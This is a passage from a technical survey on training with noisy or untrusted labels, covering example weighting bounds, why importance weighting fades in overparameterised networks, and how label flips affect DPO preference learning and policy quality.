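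Estimating the discrepancy is also difficult for large networks. With two classes, one can estimate it by flipping all the labels in one dataset and training a classifier on both datasets together. The better the classifier fits, the larger the estimated discrepancy. A network that can memorise any labels would fit almost perfectly, so the estimate would be close to 1 even if the two distributions were identical. The experiments used linear models on 25 or 100 features, which can't memorise as easily.

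Konstantinov and Lampert tested weighting on reviews of 957 Amazon products. The trusted set was 100 reviews of one product, and 100 reviews of each other product formed a separate source. The weighted model had an average error of 28.9 percent, compared with 30.1 percent for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent for training on all the data without weights. In a second test, the model learned to recognise animal attributes from one trusted group of 500 images and 59 untrusted groups. They tried 510 combinations of attribute and type of corruption. With 30 corrupted groups, weighting clearly beat training on the trusted group alone in 487 combinations. With all 59 corrupted, it matched training on the trusted group alone in every combination. They leave open how these gains depend on the size of the trusted set.

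### Weighting single examples

A weight for a whole source can't separate its correct labels from its wrong ones. Awasthi and colleagues allow a separate weight for every example, clean or noisy. For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed list of weights that add up to 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model θ satisfies

R(θ) ≤ Σwᵢℓᵢ(θ) + w̄D + 2F_w + √(Σwᵢ²) · √(log(1/δ)/2)

Here w̄ is the total weight on noisy examples, F_w is a weighted version of the Rademacher complexity, and Σwᵢ² is one over the effective sample size. D is a one-sided discrepancy, the largest amount by which any model's clean risk exceeds its noisy risk. Random label flips raise the measured error of any model that is right more than half the time, so D is zero for a set of such models, and the effect of the flips appears in the weighted loss instead.

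Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, for some model, the clean risk exceeds the weighted loss by at least w̄D, apart from sampling terms. Any bound that holds for every model must therefore include the discrepancy term, though training may never select that model.

The mismatch term, w̄D, depends only on the total weight of the noisy examples. Because the weights are fixed before anyone sees the data, moving weight from a mislabelled example to a correct one does not change this term. The version for learned weights lets them depend on the data, but it includes the penalty described earlier for moving away from a reference list. Awasthi and colleagues consider it natural to use a reference with equal weight on the clean examples and none on the noisy ones. Moving a tenth of the weight to the noisy set changes the list by 0.2 in total. The penalty is five times that change, so it reaches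 1, the largest possible loss.

Their algorithm therefore has no useful guarantee if it relies mainly on noisy data. It minimises an objective with the same kinds of term, but chooses the coefficients by cross-validation on clean data. In a simulation with 1,000 source examples, 10 percent of them corrupted, the algorithm put most of the weight on the uncorrupted ones. The corrupted examples were unusually easy to find because they all had the same input and label. The algorithm's accuracy hardly depended on the size of the clean set, and training on the clean set alone caught up as that set grew. In a fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, the algorithm reached 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent using target data alone.

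Both bounds assume that the clean set is a fair sample from the target distribution. If it isn't, they apply to the distribution it does represent, and a bound for the target must add the discrepancy between the two distributions. This extra term can't be estimated from the clean set.

### When the noisy set improves on the clean set alone

Noisy data can be useful even when the discrepancy is large. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example in which a learner must find a threshold at 0.5 on a line. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the source inputs between 0 and 2. A threshold at 1 misclassifies half of the target inputs but only a quarter of the source inputs, so the discrepancy is at least 0.25. Yet the learner finds the correct threshold from source data at the same rate as from target data, up to a constant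 factor.

They therefore measure something else, namely whether a model that is nearly optimal on the noisy distribution must also be nearly optimal on the clean one. The noisy data have transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C and every model,

(excess clean error)^ρ ≤ C · (excess noisy error)

where excess error is the error above the best in the class. For constant flips and clear-cut labels, the excess noisy error is 1 − 2ε times the excess clean error, so ρ is 1 and C is 2.5 at a flip rate of 0.3.

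The main theorem assumes two classes, independent samples and a set of models with finite VC dimension V, another measure of flexibility. It also assumes that some model is the best on both distributions. The lowest excess clean error that any method can guarantee is then, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

(V/n)^(1/((2 − b)ρ)) and (V/m)^(1/(2 − b′))

The numbers b and b′, between 0 and 1, describe how clear-cut the noisy and the clean labels are, and higher values make learning easier. The first expression depends only on the noisy set and the second only on the clean set. In the worst case, then, combining the two datasets is at most a constant factor better than using only the more informative one.

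It may not be obvious which one that is. If b = b′ and ρ = 2, then 50,000 noisy examples contribute about as much as 224 clean ones, ignoring V and constants. But if labels flip at a constant rate of 0.3, each noisy example contributes about 16 percent as much as a clean one under the corrected loss, so 50,000 of them contribute about as much as 8,000 clean ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that achieves the better rate without using example weights or knowing ρ, b or b′. It picks the model with the lowest error on the noisy set from all those whose clean-set error is statistically close to the lowest.

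If the noise changes which model is best, noisy data lead towards the wrong one. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that one can then guarantee either the clean-only rate or the noisy-data rate plus the excess clean error of the model that is best on noisy data, whichever is smaller. A larger noisy set does not reduce that excess error.

*Help Me Help You* (2024) shows that the limit is unavoidable in linear regression with p features and label variance σ². If all we know is that the best noisy predictor has an excess clean risk of at most ε₀, no method can guarantee an excess clean risk below a constant times the smaller of pσ²/m and ε₀. The proof constructs noisy labels that contain no information about the clean relationship, so n does not appear in the bound.

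DPO has this kind of bias even when the flip rate is constant. For pairs with η = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.3, perfect training on unweighted noisy labels leaves an excess clean loss of 0.076. Fitting a logistic model with p parameters to m clean pairs leaves an excess of about p/(2m), by the usual large-sample approximation. With 256 clean pairs, clean-only training therefore gives a lower clean loss than unweighted noisy training only if the model has fewer than about 39 parameters.

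Combining the datasets can beat using either one alone when the noise has a known, simple form, which the worst-case theorems don't assume. If ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, unweighted noisy training ranks the wrong answer first whenever η is between 0.50 and 0.67. Suppose the clean set has 256 examples, half with each label, and each example also has an ordinary noisy label. Estimating both noise rates from these examples and correcting for them would typically move the switching point from 0.67 to within 0.04 of 0.50. The noisy set is still needed to estimate q for every pair, because 256 examples are too few for that.

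The method of Hanneke and Kpotufe also requires the set of models to be fixed in advance. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) studies learners that must choose how flexible the model should be. Source data can still help considerably, but in some situations no procedure can match the best rate without knowing the distributions, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

### When most of the data may be adversarial

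*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes only that a fraction α of the untrusted examples are independent draws from the clean distribution. The rest can be anything, including examples chosen by an adversary who has seen the good ones. The learner also has a few verified examples. Without some assumption about α, the untrusted data could not reduce the number of verified examples needed.

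If α is one half, the adversary can submit a shifted copy of the good data, and nothing in the untrusted set shows which half is real. But the learner can produce one candidate answer for each half and use verified examples to choose between them. Charikar and colleagues extend this idea to smaller α. Their algorithm gives every example its own parameter vector and keeps all the vectors within a small ellipse. Bad examples can affect good ones only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and those that change it a lot stand out as outliers, which the algorithm removes.

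For strongly convex losses, the algorithm returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the clean optimum. If α is 0.2, ten candidates are enough. The algorithm builds the list without using the clean set, so the earlier bound for a fixed list applies. With 256 clean examples and a loss range of 1, the expected validation gap is at most 0.07, far below the bound for a learned weighting function.

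The list has limited accuracy, however. For mean estimation on data with standard deviation at most σ in every direction, the best candidate's error is at most a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α), which is 3.4σ times that constant when α = 0.2. More untrusted data doesn't shrink this bound. The average of k verified points in d dimensions can have an error of about σ√(d/k), which is 10σ for 100 points in 10,000 dimensions. The untrusted data are therefore most useful when there are few verified points compared with the number of dimensions.

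The theory requires convex losses, which language models don't have, and a limit on how much the gradients of the good examples vary in any one direction. Even for linear classification with the logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues call their bound essentially vacuous. It guarantees an excess loss of at most a constant divided by √α, while a model with all its parameters at zero already has a loss of only 0.69. DPO uses the same loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for preference pairs.

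Charikar and colleagues also prove that some error is unavoidable in mean estimation, even if the good data are Gaussian. Their lower bound on this error grows as √log(1/α), more slowly than their upper bound, and they do not close the gap. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, and that learners who use verified data to pick from such a list inherit its error. The paper studies when more accurate lists are possible, and notes that earlier work left open the best achievable rate for combining verified and untrusted data.

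## What training does with the weights

A large neural network may be able to fit every recorded label, right or wrong, so that all the losses reach zero together. It then doesn't have to fit some examples worse to fit others better, which is the tradeoff assumed in the bounds so far. A sum of non-negative losses with positive weights is zero exactly when every loss is zero, so giving a mislabelled example a weight of 0.01 doesn't change which models are best.

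### Same destination at a different pace

Of the two noisy examples from the first section, A has x = (1, 0) and the correct label +1, while B has x = (0.6, 0.8) and the recorded label −1, which should be +1. Suppose we fit θ·x to these labels with the squared loss ½(θ·x − y)², starting from zero with a step size of 1. Only θ = (1, −2) fits both labels. The clean example has x = (0.8, 0.6) and label +1, but this θ gives it a score of −0.4, which has the wrong sign.

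| Weights on A and B | θ after 1 step | θ after 10 steps | θ in the limit | Clean example wrong from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.20, −0.40) | (0.89, −1.79) | (1, −2) | step 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.84, −0.08) | (0.94, −0.91) | (1, −2) | step 17 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | (0.98, −0.01) | (0.99, −0.12) | (1, −2) | step 172 |
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | never |

Cutting B's weight to a tenth makes the error take about ten times as long to appear but does not prevent it, because training reaches the same final model unless the weight is exactly zero.

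In this example only one setting of the parameters fits both labels. A model with more parameters than examples has many such settings, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that weights do not influence which one training finds. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with squared loss, the gradient on example i is a multiple of its input xᵢ, so every step moves the parameters along some combination of the training inputs. Weights change the coefficients of that combination but cannot add a new direction. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point that training can reach fits every label. With the single example x = (1, 0) and label 1, any θ = (1, c) fits, but gradient descent leaves the second parameter at its initial value, whatever the weight.

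The argument still holds if the weights change at every step, so it also covers learned weights. It requires the training loss to reach zero, which Zhai and colleagues show happens if the step size is small enough and every weight converges to a positive value. They extend the result to very wide networks, whose parameters each move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model. The features of that model are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. Under the same conditions on the weights, the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the width.

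A penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters makes the solution depend on the example weights, but only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the labels. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most a constant times √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained on six digit images. Weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but different ones with a coefficient of 10, where the training loss stayed above zero.

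The ideal weights η/q are positive whenever the recorded label has some chance of being correct, so a model that fits every label would reach the same solution without them.

### Why the logistic loss has the same problem

The logistic loss, which DPO uses, never reaches zero, so the parameters of a model that fits every label keep growing. What matters then is the direction in which they grow. Let z be an example's margin, meaning the model's score multiplied by the label. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight w turns it into

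w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

Weighting an example by w is therefore equivalent to shifting its margin by log w. A weight of 100 shifts it by 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. In a linear model, the parameter vector's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible and doesn't depend on the example weights.

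*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for fixed weights between 1/M and M. Its bound on the remaining difference in direction shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training and settle at positive values. For wide networks with the logistic loss, they need a penalty on the parameters, because the linear approximation would fail if the parameters grew without limit.

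The conclusion changes if the model cannot fit all the labels. Xu and colleagues split the data into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it cannot, and show that the weights determine the solution on the second part. Preference data fall in the second part if the same pair has conflicting labels, but if each pair has only one label, a large enough model can fit them all.

### Experiments with class weights

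Byrd and Lipton observed the effect before anyone proved it for weighted training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), they trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), no clear relationship remained. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82 percent of test labels on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78 percent. The first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, so the two are not quite comparable.

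Flipping 5 percent of the labels in each class made little difference to this result. The test gives limited evidence about noisy labels, because each example was weighted by its recorded class, whether or not that label was correct. Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect, which fits the theory, since removing an example is the same as giving it zero weight.

A squared penalty on the parameters restored some of the influence of the example weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that dropout failed because it doesn't penalise large parameters. They object to relying on a penalty because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the example weights.

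They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, the proportion of sentence pairs it classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Positive weights can therefore have a large effect in ordinary fine-tuning, even if that effect would disappear with longer training.

### Changing the loss

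Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the model. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls like 1/z^α, where z is the margin. For α = 1, a weight w changes the tail to w/z, which is equivalent to dividing the margin by w. This has as much effect at large margins as at small ones, unlike the fixed shift that a weight produces with an exponential tail. They prove that, with the new loss, the direction a linear model approaches depends on the weights.

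They also analyse two classes of very different sizes, with a test set that contains both in equal proportions. In one high-dimensional setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5 percent, while the error with the new loss goes to zero. If one class is τ times as common as the other, the rarer class works best in this setting with a weight of about τ³, instead of its ideal weight of τ.

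Their experiments used a version of the cat and dog task with ten times as many cats as dogs, and a small sample of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to classify hair colour. They report these test accuracies, in percent:

| Training | Cats and dogs | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, no weights | 60.5 | 79.6 |
| Usual loss, ideal weights | 57.8 | 79.3 |
| New loss, ideal weights | 60.4 | 80.7 |
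| New loss, exaggerated weights | 63.0 | 82.7 |
| Usual loss, ideal weights, stopped early | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| New loss, exaggerated weights, stopped early | 63.5 | 85.9 |

In the first four rows, the networks trained until they fitted every label. The exaggerated weights are the ideal ones raised to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs, and squared for hair colour. The new loss clearly makes the weights matter again, but stopping early with the usual loss did about as well on cats and dogs and better on hair colour.

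The new loss is also less suitable for wrong labels than for unequal classes. A network that fits every label fits the wrong ones too, and giving them small weights only reduces the margin by which it fits them. In DPO, replacing the logistic loss would move the minimum of the expected loss away from logit η, so the policy would no longer learn the right preference strengths.

### Weights that reach exactly zero

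All of these results assume positive weights. Meta-Weight-Net's weights always lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the results apply to it if the weights settle at positive values. The results may not apply to methods that clip weights at zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that clipping can give zero weight to all the mislabelled examples and no others, at least for part of training.

Their theorem covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the squared loss. The network is very wide and its output is zero for every input at the start. Write f for that output, rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the residual on noisy example i, and r′ⱼ for the residual on clean example j, whose input is zⱼ. At each step, the weight of example i changes approximately in proportion to

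sᵢ = rᵢ · Σⱼ K(xᵢ, zⱼ) r′ⱼ

where the sum runs over the clean set. K is the similarity of two inputs, the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on them. This is the inner product of loss gradients from the first section, since the gradient of a squared loss is the residual times the gradient of the output.

The main assumption is that K is above some positive number γ for any two inputs of the same true class and below −γ for any two inputs of different classes. Under this assumption, training goes through three phases.

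**Alignment.** The output is still close to zero, so each residual is close to minus the label, and sᵢ is close to yᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, zⱼ) yⱼ, where yⱼ is the clean label. If yᵢ is correct, every term is positive and sᵢ is at least mγ. If yᵢ is wrong, every term is negative and sᵢ is at most −mγ. Weights start at one half and reach 1 for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one within 1 + 1/(mcγ) steps, where c is the product of the step sizes for the model and the weights. With m = 200 clean examples, γ = 0.1 and c = 0.001, this takes at most 51 steps. The theorem keeps c fixed while the model's step size shrinks, so that the weights separate before the model has changed much.

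During filtering, the model trains only on the correct labels, and its residuals on them shrink by at least a constant factor per step. As the model learns the true class of a mislabelled example, its residual on that example grows from 1 towards 2 in absolute value. The example's weight stays at zero as long as the residuals on the clean set are large enough to give a clear signal.

**After filtering.** Once the clean residuals are about as small as the approximation errors, the theorem no longer guarantees that wrong labels have zero weight. These errors are of the order of the model's step size plus one over the fourth root of the network's width. Halving the width term requires a network 16 times as wide.

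As stated, the theorem guarantees that filtering lasts until all the clean residuals are small. The proof needs an extra assumption, given only in the appendix, that a clean residual keeps a particular sign once it first becomes small. Without that assumption, the proof guarantees filtering only until the first clean example is fitted.

Requiring negative similarity between all examples of different classes is a strong condition. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker one is enough if the residuals on the clean set average close to zero: for some constant μ, K must be above μ + γ within a class and below μ − γ between classes. Under this weaker condition, the clean set must be balanced. Suppose K is 0.9 within a class and 0.6 between classes. With five clean examples of each class, an example correctly labelled + gets a signal of 5 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.5. With three + and seven − clean examples,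 the signal is 3 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.6 = −1.5, so the example loses weight even though its label is correct.

### Why filtering can fail, and when to stop

The weights stop being reliable when the model nears a minimum of the clean-set loss. Each example's weight is learned from the slope of the clean-set loss along that example's gradient, and near a minimum this slope is close to zero for every example, mislabelled or not.

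With the squared loss, the signal can reverse. Suppose the model outputs 1.02 both on a clean example labelled +1 and on a similar noisy example wrongly labelled −1. The output on the clean example is slightly too high, so the wrong label reduces the clean loss by pulling that output down. The residual is 0.02 on the clean example and 2.02 on the noisy one, so with a positive K the signal is positive and the noisy example's weight rises above zero. If such weights settled at positive values, the result of Zhai and colleagues would apply again, and long enough training would undo the filtering. In a test on two kinds of handwritten digit, Zhang and colleagues saw the weights of mislabelled images drift slightly above zero late in training.

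Stopping when the clean-set loss levels off therefore makes sense. It also limits the number of outer steps, which reduces overfitting to the clean set. For preference data, levelling off is a better criterion than a loss near zero, because people disagree enough to keep even the best possible loss well above zero.

Another option is to freeze the weights once they have separated into zeros and ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, this would keep every wrong label out for the rest of training. But freezing would be a mistake where people really disagree. If 80 percent of people prefer y₁, the alignment phase pushes the weight of every label for y₂ towards zero, including the honest ones. When the model's implied preference for y₁ passes 80 percent, the signal reverses and those labels correctly regain weight. Freezing the weights would prevent this correction and let the policy become more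 and more certain.

Neither option has a bound on clean risk. Zhai and colleagues exclude early stopping from their analysis. They cite earlier comparisons on realistic tasks in which weighting did not significantly beat unweighted training, even with early stopping. Those comparisons concern changes in the data distribution, not wrong labels.

### Tests with 2,000 clean images

Zhang and colleagues also propose a cheaper method based on their analysis. It compares each noisy image with the clean images using the features in the network's last hidden layer, and raises the image's weight if it resembles clean images with the same label. The method leaves out the residuals, so its signal need not fade as the clean-set loss falls. They compared it with Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 2,000 clean images to update the weights. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

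| Dataset and noise | Unweighted | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 87.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 78.2 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 85.0 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 58.7 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 42.5 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
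| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

At its last epoch, Meta-Weight-Net did worse than unweighted training on CIFAR-10 and only 3 to 4 points better on CIFAR-100. It was 4 to 12 points better at its best epoch than at its last. Stopping at the best epoch would have closed more than four fifths of the gap to the feature-based method on CIFAR-10, but less than a third on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, so the choice of weights mattered much more there. The best-epoch figures are optimistic if test accuracy determined which epoch was best.

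A version that measures similarity with gradients, as in the theorem, came within one point of the feature-based version in every row. The new method also beat its competitors on labels with natural errors, but by a smaller margin. Trained on 120,000 of the clothing photographs from shopping sites, it reached 74.2 percent on test images with verified labels, compared with 73.3 percent for the best alternative and 68.9 percent for unweighted training.

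These results support the idea of comparing noisy examples with clean ones, but they do not test the theorem, because the networks had ordinary widths and up to 100 classes, and the feature-based update is not the one in the proof. Several competing methods use no clean images, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained on the noisy data plus the 2,000 clean images. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra information in the clean images rather than from the weights.

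### Does the similarity assumption hold for preference pairs?

Zhang and colleagues do not discuss preference learning, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions. The alignment phase seems to carry over to DPO quite well, because the implicit reward difference u starts at zero for every pair, just as the network's output does in the theorem. At that point, the logistic loss only halves the residuals.

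The similarity assumption is harder to accept. "The first response is better" is not a natural class in the way that images of dogs are, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses both the label and the gradient of u. The assumption therefore requires that, if we write every pair with the truly better response first, the gradients of u for any two pairs have an inner product above γ. Allowing a constant μ doesn't help, because for the relaxed assumption to hold under either order, the inner product would have to exceed γ + |μ|, which is stricter.

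A preference dataset can contain some pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal, and others in which a refusal is preferred to help with something dangerous. Even if all the labels are correct, training on the first kind of pair makes refusals less likely, while training on the second makes them more likely. Their gradients may point in opposing directions unless the model already separates the two kinds of request well.

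Suppose the clean set has 80 pairs that reward helpfulness and 20 that reward refusal, and the similarity is 1 between pairs of the same kind and −0.5 between pairs of different kinds. Up to a constant, a correct refusal pair starts with a signal of 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −20, and its weight falls to zero. A refusal pair with a flipped label starts with +20, and its weight rises to 1. The filter would therefore keep the wrong labels for dangerous requests and discard the right ones. With these similarities, the signal has the correct sign only if refusal pairs make up more than a third of the clean set.

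The error may be temporary if the weights keep changing. As the model learns from the helpfulness pairs, its residuals on them shrink, while those on the clean refusal pairs stay large or grow. In this example, the signal starts to favour correct refusal pairs once their average residual is more than twice that of the helpfulness pairs. Freezing the weights before then would make the error permanent, and stopping training early could leave too little time to correct it.

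A developer can check the assumption before training by putting the better response first in each clean pair and computing the inner products between the pairs' gradients. If many are negative, comparing each noisy pair only with clean pairs of the same kind would be safer, but this requires enough clean pairs of every kind.

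## From preference loss to the quality of the policy

The bounds so far concern the expected loss on collected pairs, but a policy's quality depends on the responses it generates. Inferring that a policy is good from a low loss on those pairs requires showing first that the low loss implies accurate reward differences, and then that accurate reward differences lead to good responses. Both steps require assumptions that a low loss does not establish.

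### From loss to reward differences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, logit η is the true reward difference, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The clean DPO loss on a pair is smallest at u = logit η, so a policy that reaches this minimum has an implicit reward difference equal to the true one on that pair.

A loss slightly above the minimum leaves room for error, and the curvature of the loss determines how much. The second derivative with respect to u is σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks as u moves away from it. If u and the true difference both stay between −B and B, then, on average over pairs,

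(error in u)² ≤ 2 · (excess loss)/σ′(B)

An excess loss of 0.01 limits the root-mean-square error to 0.32 if B is 1, 0.44 if B is 2 and 1.73 if B is 5. The bound is weak for large B because the loss is insensitive to errors on pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same response. If 99 percent of people prefer y₁ and the model predicts 95 percent, u is too small by 1.65, but the excess loss is only 0.025. The same error in u on an evenly split pair gives an excess loss of 0.31. With β = 0.1, either error makes the policy's probability ratio wrong by a factor of about 15 million.

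If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, there may be no true reward differences to find. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30. No set of rewards produces this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, with an excess loss of 0.08 on every pair.

The inequality also uses the excess loss over a perfect predictor, while R − R*, the excess clean risk, is measured against the best model in the policy class. The two agree only if the class contains the target π*, the policy whose implicit reward differences are all correct. If the best model in the class has a loss 0.02 above that of a perfect predictor, then with B = 2 the bound on the error in u stays at or above 0.62 however much data there is.

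### From reward differences to responses

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model π₀. The target π* maximises J. The trained policy π̂ maximises a version of J with its own implicit rewards in place of the true ones, as every policy does. Judged by those implicit rewards, π* is no better than π̂, so any advantage it has under the true rewards must come from the difference between the two sets of rewards. This gives

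J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ average absolute error in u, over pairs with one response from π* and one from π̂

Low clean risk limits the error on a different set of pairs, usually ones in which π₀ wrote both responses. Coverage connects the two. Let C be the largest factor by which any pair is more common among the pairs in this inequality than among the clean pairs. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(2C · (excess loss)/σ′(B))

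With B = 2 and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is 0.44 if C = 1 and 4.4 if C = 100. The second bound is uninformative, because two numbers between −2 and 2 never differ by more than 4. Nobody can compute C in advance, because it depends on the unknown target and on the policy that training will produce.

### High accuracy and a poor policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The training pairs come from the reference model, β is 0.1, and the model has learned to reward confidence:

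| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Implicit reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and confident | 60% | 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| B, vague | 39.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.001% |
| C, wrong and very confident | 0.1% | −1 | 2 | 97.3% |

Among pairs of different responses, 99.6 percent compare A with B, and the model ranks these correctly with the right margin. Its preference accuracy is therefore 99.6 percent and its excess loss is 0.004. But its responses have an average true reward of −0.95, compared with 0.60 for the reference model and 1.00 for the target. The coverage constant is about 390. A clean set of 256 such pairs has a 34 percent chance of containing no example of response C, in which case the model ranks every pair in the set correctly.

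Much of the harm to the policy comes from the small β. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 1, the same implicit rewards would give C a probability of only 0.4 percent.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it stays the same if both fall by a factor of a thousand. The lost probability then goes to other responses, and the preference pair contains no information about whether those are any good.

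Ranking accuracy and response quality can also diverge sharply in experiments. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model with DPO after flipping 10 percent of the labels. The trained model ranked 93.5 percent of clean test pairs correctly, but a judge model preferred its responses to those of its starting model only 34 percent of the time. Their result does not show whether coverage caused this gap.

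### A bound for a known flip rate

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) bound the average reward of a policy trained on noisy pairs. Their method, robust DPO, uses the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues with a constant flip rate ε below one half. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model generated both responses in each pair, and that the policy class contains the target policy.

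The main result is for log-linear policies, in which π(y|x) is proportional to e^(θ·φ(x,y)). Here φ is a fixed list of d features, such as the output of a language model without its last layer, and training adjusts only θ. Both the features and θ have limited size, which keeps u between −B and B. With high probability, the average reward of π̂ falls short of that of π* by at most the order of

√κ/(σ′(B)β(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n) + √κ · (d/n)^(1/4)

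with the largest reward and the size limits held fixed. The proof goes from the loss to the reward in four steps:

1. At the target's parameters, the gradient of the corrected loss averages zero, apart from a sampling error of order √(d/n). Dividing that error by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the error in θ. Flips reduce the curvature by a factor of 1 − 2ε, if one leaves out the constant that rescales the corrected loss, while the sampling error stays about the same size.
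2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and π̂ is half the squared error in θ, with each direction scaled by the variance of the features under a policy between the two.
3. The training pairs reveal that error only in directions in which the reference model's responses vary. The constant κ is the largest factor by which the feature variance under any policy in the class exceeds the variance under the reference model, in any direction.
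4. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies that are close in divergence have similar average rewards.

The constant κ replaces C and is finite only if the reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. In the example, a feature that is 1 for response C and 0 otherwise has variance 0.001 under the reference model and 0.25 under a policy that produces C half the time. If the class includes such a policy, κ is at least 250. Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect κ to grow in proportion to d when the features are bounded.

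The second term of the bound does not depend on ε, and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. They drop it when the training pairs vary in every feature direction. The number of pairs needed for a shortfall of at most Δ is then of the order of

n = κd/(Δ²σ′(B)²β²(1 − 2ε)²)

A flip rate of 0.3 multiplies this number by 6.25, and a rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 25. With rewards between 0 and 1, 100 features, κ = 10, B = 2, β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.9 billion pairs with no flips and 5.7 billion at a flip rate of 0.3, before any constants. These numbers are so large that the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement changes with noise than for deciding how much data to collect.

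For neural networks, the bound on the parameter error has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the network's output. This term increases with the flip rate and does not shrink as n grows. Chowdhury and colleagues say that a similar argument extends the reward bound to neural policies, but because of this term, the extended bound does not shrink to zero as n grows either. In practice, they tune the flip rate by cross-validation, while the theorem assumes it is known.

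A similar bound holds for the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. When the reference model covers the feature space well, the two bounds are of roughly the same order, so preference measurements are a reasonable guide to reward. In the three-response example, coverage is too poor for this to hold.

### The first steps of training

Ordinary DPO does not account for flips but often tolerates a fair number of them. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain this by analysing a limited number of training steps instead of the final minimum. Their theorem covers DPO and two related losses, IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss.

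Each prompt in their setup has a feature vector of length 1 and two possible responses, both a single token. Half of the prompts cluster around a direction for which the first token is better, and the other half around a direction for which the second is better. Training adjusts only the last layer. At the start, u is zero for every pair and all pairs have gradients of equal size, so the update follows the difference between the average features of the two labelled groups. On average, random flips multiply this difference by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it but leaves its direction unchanged. With enough pairs, the model therefore still learns the right boundary.

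Let γ measure how tightly the clusters concentrate and d the number of features. With high probability, the proportion of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · e^(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), provided that ε ≤ ½ − K · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n/n)

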